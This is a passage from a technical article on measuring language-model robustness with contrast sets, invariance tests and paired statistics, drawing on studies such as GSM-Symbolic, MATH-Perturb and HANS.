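| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

This is good evidence for IMDb and ROPES, where the models' scores fell far more than people's did. On Quoref, harder questions or bad labels might account for nearly half of the drop in the model's score. On PERSPECTRUM, the gap between 1.2 and 4.6 points is too small to mean much with about 100 examples.

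The other six datasets had no human check, including DROP and MC-TACO, which had the largest falls. Some DROP edits were harder by design because they added a reasoning step. But in a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored highest on these, at 67.5. It scored 53.2 on edits that reversed part of the question, such as changing "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 on edits that reordered events. Extra reasoning steps therefore can't explain most of the fall on DROP.

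For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Three people made and checked 947 DROP edits in about 16 hours. Film reviews are longer, and 588 of them took about 70 hours. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators also write its contrast sets, because they know best which skills it should test, and that they release both together. They also advise recording the type of each edit, which made the breakdown for DROP possible.

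### How accuracy limits consistency

A model with low accuracy can't have high consistency, so the two figures need to be read together. Take contrast sets with one edit each. Let *a* be the share of originals the model gets right, *b* the share of edits it gets right, and *c* its consistency. The model can't get both right more often than it gets either one right, so *c* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. It gets the original wrong in a share 1 − *a* of the pairs and the edit wrong in a share 1 − *b*. Even if these errors never fall on the same pair, they spoil only (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the pairs, and the model gets both versions right in the rest:

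a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ the smaller of a and b

If *a* + *b* is less than 1, the lower limit is zero.

The formula holds only if *a* and *b* cover the same pairs. For PERSPECTRUM, the study's appendix describes 217 edits forming 217 pairs but doesn't specify which originals the 90.3% covers. Scores of 196, 186 and 171 correct out of 217 would give 90.3%, 85.7% and 78.8%. This match supports the assumption that all three figures cover the same 217 pairs but doesn't prove it, because about a fifth of percentages with one decimal place match some whole number out of 217 after rounding.

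If the scores do cover the same pairs, consistency must be between 76.0% and 85.7%. It would be 77.4% (0.903 × 0.857) if errors on the originals and on the edits were unrelated. The reported 78.8% is only three pairs higher, so consistency adds almost no information to the two accuracies here.

The IMDb figures fail the same check. The lower limit on consistency is 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, but the reported consistency is 77.8%. Rounding can't explain this small difference, so the three figures can't all describe the same 488 pairs.

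In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) propose "relative consistency", which compares a model's consistency with the values possible at its accuracy. A model scores 100% when it is as consistent as its accuracy allows. They found that using this measure can change how one model's consistency compares with another's.

### The parser that did not change its mind

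Consistency in the treebank row is far lower than one would expect from the accuracies. The model was a parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". An expert changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that the phrase belongs to "demanded". The set has 150 pairs. Half of the edits switch the phrase from belonging to a verb to belonging to a noun, and the other half switch it from a noun to a verb.

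Parsers of this design attached 95.7% of words correctly on a standard test. On these phrases, the parser was right for 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. The appendix confirms that the 64.7% is for the unaltered versions of the same sentences, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of pairs:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 26 | 71 |
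| **Original wrong** | 43 | 10 |

If the parser's errors on the two versions of a sentence had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 45 pairs, but it did so in only 26 (17.3%). In 114 pairs it got exactly one version right. Since there are only two reasonable attachments and the edit switches the correct one, this normally means the parser chose the same attachment both times. It seems to have ignored the content of the phrase in about three quarters of the pairs.

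Gardner and colleagues suggest that the parser relied on word affinity. Given "demanded talks with", it would attach "with" to whichever of the two earlier words had the stronger association with it, regardless of what came next. The results support the claim that the parser made little use of the phrase, but they are weaker evidence that affinity was the reason. A parser that always attached the phrase to the noun would also never change its choice, but it would be right on exactly half of the originals. This parser was right on 64.7%, so something in the individual sentences must have guided it. That could have been word affinity or other words that the edit left in place. Swapping the verb or the noun while keeping the phrase would help distinguish these explanations.

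The sentences were also difficult before editing. The parser was right 64.7% of the time on them, compared with 79.0% for all prepositions in the original data. Nobody tested people on the edited versions. Each edit took 10 to 15 minutes to write, because few sentences allowed such a change and the annotator also had to mark the new grammatical structure. Even so, ordinary test data might never have exposed the problem, since any particular sequence, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

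Today's language models don't normally produce parses, which makes the test hard to repeat. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, left it out of their study of contrast sets because prompting a model to parse worked so badly. A later experiment in Turkish tests something similar without a parse. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used 40 sentences like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. In other sentences, the other noun is more likely.

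The choices of 86 Turkish speakers depended strongly on which reading was more plausible. Karakaş then compared the log-probabilities that three language models gave to continuations spelling out each reading. Plausibility had a weak or unstable effect on these log-probabilities, or moved them in the wrong direction. The largest model was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models. The tasks also differed, since people answered a direct question and the models did not.

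### Keeping models out of the editing, and letting them in

Gardner and colleagues didn't let experts see a model's answers while editing, except on a handful of trial edits. Experts who can see which edits a model gets wrong tend to write more like them, and the set then measures that model's particular weaknesses. A later model could score better just because its weaknesses are different. Searching for one model's failures is reasonable when the aim is to repair that model, as with AdaTest, but it makes comparisons between models unfair.

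They also doubted that a program could write the edits. Rules can easily produce paraphrases, but changing the right answer usually requires a system that can already do the task. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) partly avoided this difficulty by relaxing the definition of a contrast set so that the label need not change. Its software parses a sentence, applies one or more of seven grammatical rules and generates a new sentence. Others replaced the answer in a reading passage with another name, according to *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023). That paper rejected automatically generated questions for its own test because too many would have been factually wrong.

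Language models have since made label-changing edits easy to produce. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) took 500 SNLI examples for each of the three labels and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite each example once for each of the other two labels, producing 3,000 edits. People checked 10% of the edits and judged their quality consistently high. The labels on the other 2,700 are correct only if Gemini made the requested changes.

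Even a correctly labelled edit may not be useful. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compared machine-written contrast sets with the expert set for IMDb. Models often scored higher on the sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test, which suggests these edits were too easy. Perhaps a language model asked to make a review negative makes it obviously negative. The sets written by other language models lowered scores about as much as human edits do.

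Some automatic methods also use a measure that is wrong for contrast sets. *iFlip* (2026) generates edits meant to change a model's prediction, and one of its scores is the share of edits that do. By that measure, "demanded talks with great urgency" would be a failed edit, because the right answer changed but the parser's answer probably did not. A contrast set needs such edits, and keeping only the edits that changed the model's prediction would remove most of the evidence of a fault like the parser's.

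Current models can do many of these tasks well, so the practical objection to automatic editing is much weaker than it was in 2020. The objection about bias remains. Tang and Qu found that filtering minimal pairs with one language model raised other models' scores, so the bias may extend beyond the model that does the editing or checking.

### Results since 2020

Gupta and colleagues repeated the text-based tests, except parsing, on Flan-T5-11B, a model whose training included the original training data for these tasks. Consistency was much higher than in 2020 on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but not on BoolQ or DROP. It was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not raise consistency on any of the sets.

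Film reviews are now fairly easy for language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four 2026 models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 2,438 pairs of reviews that crowd workers had edited. Gardner and colleagues drew their IMDb reviews from the same collection. Accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%, and the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right was within 0.8 percentage points of what unrelated errors would produce. That implies consistency of roughly 84% to 90%. However, the reviews have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Wang and Song conclude that paired accuracy adds little here, but the correlation between errors within a pair can still distinguish a systematic bias from random mistakes. In the parser's case, that correlation was strongly negative.

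Negation remains hard for small models. CondaQA contains questions about Wikipedia passages that include a negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes how crowd workers edited each passage by paraphrasing it, removing the negation, or changing which part of the sentence the negation applies to. Each group of questions covers the original passage and its three edited versions. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report that Llama 3.2 3B answered 58.9% of the questions correctly but got all four versions right in only 14.8% of the groups. Four independent answers at that accuracy would all be right 12% of the time, so most of the gap comes from requiring four right answers.

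Larger models can also fail to change an answer when they should. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found this in open and commercial models when it added a negation to a question. In the six open models, the more confident a model had been in its original answer, the less likely it was to change it. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports that models sometimes repeat the original answer to edited maths problems too.

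Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, apply the all-or-nothing score to 350 logic questions with four rewordings each. Only one of the four, which adds a negation, is meant to reverse a yes-or-no answer, so this is mostly a test of invariance. The models, tested in April 2026, are no longer the latest:

| Model | Original question right (%) | All five versions right (%) |
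|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini did well on the answer-reversing edit (94.6%) and much worse when "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P" (72.4%). Turning on reasoning mode raised its consistency to 85.4%. For the full GPT-5.4, reasoning made no difference overall, because large gains on nested negations offset a steep drop on questions about "all" and "some". On those questions it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and Gu and Chen marked every one wrong. Some of those answers may be defensible if the questions move from "all" to "some", since in modern logic "all A are B" can be true when there are no As.

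How a benchmark presents the edits also matters. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets to test whether a model's answers change when they should. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests for the EU's AI Act, also uses both. For BoolQ, it shows the model the original question with its correct answer and then asks the edited question, whose answer is always the opposite. A model could get every item right by reversing the answer it has just seen, without reading the passage.

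*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) shows a pattern like the parser's in a very different skill. It tests whether models can predict which of several neural-network designs or training methods will work best on a dataset. In its paired version, the two questions in each pair have the same candidates but different datasets, and the winner changes with the dataset. Models chose the familiar favourite about equally often on both sides of the pairs, so their accuracy on one side depended largely on how often the favourite won there.

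## Telling a real change from noise in generated answers

Most of the tests described so far produce a label or a probability, so a program can easily check whether the output has changed. Chat models write free text, which is harder to compare. If a tester rewords a question and gets a different answer, the new wording may be the reason, but the model might also have answered differently if asked the original question again. The two answers may also differ only in wording and mean the same thing.

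### When two answers count as the same

The simplest approach is to ask questions whose answers a program can compare. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited competition problems. Its program standardises the notation of each final answer, then uses algebra software to check whether it equals the correct one, so 2/4 would match 1/2.

Comparing longer answers requires judging their meaning. A common method scores how similar two texts are in meaning, but it can miss a negation. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. To check reworded medical questions, they instead use models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and they require each version to follow from the other. The same check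 works for answers. For example, "The patient has severe pneumonia" implies "The patient has pneumonia", but not the reverse, so the two would not count as equivalent.

A language model can also act as the judge, but two judges may disagree. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether details added to maths problems were really irrelevant. One accepted 12% of the details and the other 36%, and their agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.32). They were judging questions, but judges can disagree about answers too, so a reported rate of changed answers depends partly on who decides what counts as a change.

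### How often a model disagrees with itself

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, whatever the wording. Two runs differ if the first gives A and the second B, or the other way round:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

A tester who ran the original and the reworded question once each would see the answer change 32% of the time, even though the wording has no effect.

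Real models can be at least this variable. Huang and colleagues ran two of their problems 20 times each. OpenAI's o1-mini solved one of them in 75% of runs, so in about 38% of pairs of runs, one answer would be right and the other wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the other problem in half of its runs.

Testers can separate the effect of an edit from noise by repeating the unedited prompt and using the same judge to measure how often the answer changes. If answers differ in 32% of pairs of original runs and in 32% of pairs with one original and one edited run, there is no sign of sensitivity to wording. The edited prompt needs repeating too, because an edit can make answers more consistent. For example, if the new wording raises the share of A answers from 80% to 95%, the original and edited runs differ in only 23% of pairs. That is less than the 32% for pairs of original runs, although the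 wording clearly matters.

If *p* and *q* are the shares of A answers under the two wordings, and A and B are the only answers, then:

disagreement between wordings = average disagreement within each wording + (p − q)²

In the example, the last term is 0.15², or about 2 percentage points. Because of the square, even a substantial effect barely raises the rate of changed answers. Comparing *p* and *q* directly is usually better. With 20 runs of each wording, the gap of 15 points is about 1.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), but with 100 runs of each it is more than three times.

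Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Testers can reduce the noise by setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. However, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that many reasoning models allow only a temperature of 1. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate small effects. If an edit lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 51% to 49%, the model may switch from always giving that answer to never giving it.

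### Comparing answers in pairs

A tester with many questions usually wants to know whether an edit changed the model's accuracy. Each question has an original and an edited version, so the results come in pairs. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 120 | 30 |
| **Original wrong** | 12 | 38 |

Accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall, and it uses only the 42 questions on which the two versions had different results. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to fall in either group, giving about 21 in each. The test measures the departure from an even split:

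(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 7.7 about 0.5% of the time, so a result of 7.7 is good evidence that the edited versions are harder. The same difference of 18 would be little evidence in a larger, noisier test. If 309 questions had favoured one version and 291 the other, the result would be 18² / 600, or 0.54.

McNemar's test cannot detect changes that cancel out. If 21 answers change from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong, the test statistic is zero whether the changes are random or the edit helps on some questions and hurts on others. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases.

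### Why 1,000 fillings are not 1,000 tests

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true of sentences made from a template. Suppose a tester fills "I didn't love the {thing}" with 1,000 nouns. A model will probably get nearly all of the sentences right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it can handle this construction. The results give a precise failure rate for this template but hardly any information about negation in general.

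A standard formula estimates how many independent tests a set is worth. If each template has *m* fillings, *N* is the total number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, then:

effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If results for fillings of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 fillings of one template give about as much information as two independent tests. At the same correlation, 5,000 questions split evenly across 100 templates would give about as much information as 196 independent tests.

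Researchers can resample whole templates to estimate how much a result depends on the particular ones used. From a set of 100, they draw 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the result. They repeat this thousands of times. The more the recalculated results vary, the more the conclusion depends on the choice of templates.

### Irrelevant sentences and reworded questions

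Several recent studies apply invariance tests, in which an edit to the input should leave the output the same, to models that generate text. These studies differ a great deal in how well they separate the effect of the edit from noise.

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs and controls. They asked five open models to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. In some runs, a similar sentence came first, with "his" or "her" referring to the customer. In others, an unrelated sentence without pronouns came first. They used 360 templates and presented the two options in both orders.

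Adding unrelated sentences shifted the answers somewhat, so part of the change comes from adding any text. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the customer's pronoun had a larger average effect than the unrelated sentences. The models tended to give the mechanic the same gender as the customer. Without an opening sentence, four models' choices correlated with gender stereotypes about the person's role, but nearly all of these correlations disappeared when the customer's pronoun came first.

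Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a general tendency to repeat the pronoun could explain the results. It could not in 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model. This finding is less secure than the main one because it depended heavily on the order of the options. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the share was more than a quarter with the masculine option first and 3% with the feminine option first. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether people would ignore the customer's pronoun when forced to guess.

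In a more practical case, Alkaeed and colleagues took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten ways, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the check that the original and reworded versions each follow from the other. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 remained.

The group tested 16 small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the option letter with the highest probability as each model's answer, so there was no sampling noise. On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the dataset. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. This second figure tends to rise with the number of rewordings, since one change among about nine is enough for a question to count.

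Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. On one dataset, the compressed Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 7% of rewordings, compared with 3% at full precision. Alkaeed and colleagues also compared medical models with general-purpose models of the same family and size. They randomly swapped the two models' results on individual questions, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often it produced a difference as large as the real one. Most of the differences in stability could easily have been due to chance.

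A model can give stable answers and still be inaccurate. On the harder of the two datasets, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the smallest share of questions on which a rewording changed whether it was right, but its accuracy was only 29%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. The medical version of Qwen3 8B had the highest accuracy, 72%, and the largest share of such questions. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, found a more extreme example when testing whether 21 models give consistent probabilities for related questions. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100, below the 89.4 scored by a reference system that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability.

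*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) provides weaker evidence. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues gave seven open models 19 science and maths problems in eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, the same facts in a different order, and a business setting. The paper calls the models agents, but the task was to write a solution. A response counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for GPT-OSS 20B to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B.

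Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so much of the variation could be noise. The score measures how closely a text resembles the reference, so it can change even when the final answer does not. One of the eight versions also adds a contrast with another scenario, and de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly preserve the meaning.

They conclude that larger models are less stable than smaller ones from the same family. Their stability rates support this only for Qwen3, where the larger model scored 69.7% and the smaller one scored higher. The larger model was more stable in the Hermes family (67.1% against 50.7%) and in GPT-OSS (64.5% against 27.0%).

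### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known dispute about noise concerns school maths problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates. They filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers, which gave 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the 100-question test. They also wrote a variant called NoOp, which adds a detail that should not affect the answer. All 25 models they tested are now out of date. These are the scores (%) of six of them:

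| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions may have leaked into the training data, and that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically. Some entries in their full table look like mistakes, because in five pairs of models, the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions have identical scores and standard deviations on the new questions.

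In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that many of the reported differences could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the average of the 50 new scores with the original score and treated the original as exact, but it comes from only 100 questions and is uncertain by three or four points.

Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points, but whether that is a real change depends on how the original score is treated. If the original score is exact, the fall is about ten times its standard error, which is overwhelming evidence of a real change. Allowing for uncertainty in the original score reduces this to about 1.2 times, which is well within chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

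They reject those assumptions, however. They think somebody who understands a school maths question will get it right whatever the names are, so scores should hardly vary between fillings. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 versions had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. This is unsurprising, since a model with an independent 82% chance of getting each question right would show about the same spread. But a model that always solved some templates and always failed the rest would show no spread. Because the temperature was effectively zero, the variation is good evidence that the fillings matter, though it doesn't show that the original questions were easier than the new ones.

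Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty and resamples whole templates, so it accounts for both the pairing and the dependence between fillings. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly in accuracy when tested individually, and chance alone would produce about one such result. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats.

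The new questions also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues found that half of the remaining cases were no longer significant once they accounted for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for arithmetic errors and thought them too rare to matter much. In solutions by Gemma 2 9B, 98.9% of individual calculations were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new questions. But if errors are independent and a question needs four calculations, the chance of at least one error rises from 4.3% to 6.6%. That could explain about two points of the model's eight-point fall.

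A non-significant result does not prove that there was no fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 of 25 models that did better on the original questions. Taken together, these results are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have scored higher on them.

### Irrelevant details

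The drops in accuracy on NoOp are far too large to be noise, but people disagree about whether the added details were irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp questions were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the details as clearly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the falls was statistically distinguishable from zero.

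The excluded details included the previous month's price for the same item, which a model could reasonably try to use. GPT-4o was also tested in the 2024 study, where irrelevant details lowered its score by more than 30 points, so its improvement comes from the choice of questions and not from progress in AI.

However, the filtering may have removed too many details. A language model may label a detail as ambiguous because it would confuse a language model, and removing such details would make the test easier. Tang and Qu found a similar effect when models filtered minimal pairs. Some of the mistakes published in 2024 are also hard to blame on ambiguity. In one example, small kiwis should still have been counted as kiwis. In another, o1-preview took 10% off prices that the question gave as current, because prices had been lower the year before. People would need to judge the details independently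 to establish how many of the original failures were real.

### MATH-Perturb

MATH-Perturb tests whether models notice that a familiar method no longer works. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Each problem got a simple edit, which leaves the method of solution intact, and a hard edit, which makes the original method fail. Both edits change the answer and as little of the text as possible. The models date from 2024 and the beginning of 2025, so the scores (%) say little about current systems:

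| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Noise can't explain the falls in score on the hard edits. Going by its scores, o1-mini solved 263 originals and 219 hard edits. McNemar's test gives a statistic between 25 and 44, depending on how the errors overlap, which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The result for the simple edits is less clear. GPT-4o solved 187 originals and 173 simple edits, so the statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 14, and the overall scores alone can't show whether the fall was more than chance.

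One comparison does suggest memorisation. Some of the problems came from MATH's training set and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, scored 32.3% on the original training problems and 7.3% on simple edits of them. On the test problems, its score went from 5.2% to 7.8%.

The hard edits also require more advanced skills, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model was applying a memorised method. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, meaning that the model ignored the change or used the old method without checking that it still applied. With only 20 solutions, o1-mini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

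Repeated runs show how often a model makes the error in a published example. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit together. The edited version gives the three an order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the answer from 1/12 to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published solution to the edited version gives 1/12. In 20 further runs, it was right half the time and made this kind of error about three times, or in 30% of its wrong answers.

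Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the hard-edited version. This corrected many errors but introduced nearly as many new ones, so most models gained less than five points. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to the old solution misleading the models. That is plausible, but running an unchanged prompt twice would also remove some errors and introduce others. Measuring the effect therefore requires a second run without the worked example.

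## Inferring a cause from a pattern of failures

After ruling out noise, a tester has to explain the remaining failures. Nearly every pattern of failures fits several causes, so finding one that fits isn't enough. One parser kept attaching "with" to the same word, as the theory of word affinity predicts, but other theories predicted much the same behaviour.

### Comparing rival causes

A better approach is to write down the rival causes before testing, work out what each one predicts, and choose inputs on which the predictions differ. In the hotel-review example, a model that ignores "not" and a model that treats it as an unpleasant word both get "The room was not bad" wrong. Sentences like "The room was not good" would help the tester choose between these causes, but more sentences like the first would not.

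Causes rarely predict an answer with certainty. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one cause over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if cause A is true) / P(result, if cause B is true)

Suppose a model that ignores "not" would call 90% of sentences like "The room was not good" positive, and a model that treats "not" as unpleasant would call 30% of them positive. Each "positive" answer then has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in favour of the model ignoring "not". Each "negative" answer has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. If ten such sentences get eight positive answers and two negative ones, the combined ratio is:

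3⁸ × (1/7)² ≈ 134

A tester who began by thinking the unpleasant-word explanation four times as likely should now favour the other explanation by about 33 to 1.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the answers are independent given the cause, which is rarely true when the sentences come from one template. The calculation also covers only the causes on the tester's list. A model that uses only the last word of each sentence would give the same answers as one that ignores "not". Telling them apart would require a different kind of sentence, such as "Not good, this room".

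Kumar and colleagues used this reasoning in their 2026 pronoun experiment to check whether a simple tendency to repeat the previous pronoun could explain the results.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested models trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs from several kinds of text. They identified three shortcuts that such models might have learned and built a test set, HANS, around examples where those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

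| Shortcut | Rule | Pair where it is right | Pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence follows if all its words are in the first sentence | The lawyer was advised by the actor / The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | A sentence follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first | Angry tourists helped the lawyer / Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced |
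| Constituent | A sentence follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted / The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept |

The MNLI training data gave the researchers good reason to suspect these shortcuts. In that data, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. The subsequence rule has 1,274 pairs for it and 72 against, and the constituent rule has 1,004 for and 58 against. Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence but not the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these pairs by learning a separate rule about negation.

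HANS has ten templates for each of three shortcuts. The shortcut gives the right answer for five of them and the wrong answer for the other five. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it with the first sentence. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that failures would be less likely to come from an unfamiliar use of a verb.

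They tested four models. DA ignores word order entirely, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN receives a parse of each sentence, and BERT is a transformer that had already learned from a large amount of other text. These are the accuracies (%), with guessing at 50% on HANS:

| Test | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
| Overlap pairs, shortcut right | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
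| Subsequence pairs, shortcut right | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Constituent pairs, shortcut right | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| Overlap pairs, shortcut wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Subsequence pairs, shortcut wrong | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Constituent pairs, shortcut wrong | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

All four models are long obsolete, and their scores are now only of historical interest. On the related task of answering logic questions, the models that Gu and Chen tested in 2026 rarely got the original questions wrong. HANS is still worth studying for its design and because researchers have used it to test many rival explanations.

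Another possible explanation is that the sentences are hard, but difficulty alone does not predict BERT's pattern of errors. Crowd workers got only 76% right, although three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, scoring 75% when the second sentence followed from the first and 77% when it didn't, whereas BERT was nearly perfect on one kind and nearly always wrong on the other.

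Another possible explanation is that BERT tends to answer "it follows" regardless of the sentences. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules this out as a general habit, but BERT might still do it for short, simple sentences like those in HANS. HANS can't test this, because in every pair the second sentence uses only words from the first. Adding pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The doctor visited the artist" would help, because a model with this habit would answer "it follows", while a model using only the overlap shortcut would have no reason to.

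### Separating nested shortcuts

The three shortcuts are nested. A complete grammatical unit is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run of words overlaps completely with the sentence it comes from. A pair that the constituent shortcut gets wrong is therefore one that all three get wrong. To keep the shortcuts apart as far as possible, McCoy and colleagues made sure that the pairs for a broad shortcut did not also fit a narrower one. This is what each shortcut predicts when the second sentence does not follow:

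| Pairs | Overlap shortcut | Subsequence shortcut | Constituent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Fails | No prediction | No prediction |
| Subsequence | Fails | Fails | No prediction |
| Constituent | Fails | Fails | Fails |

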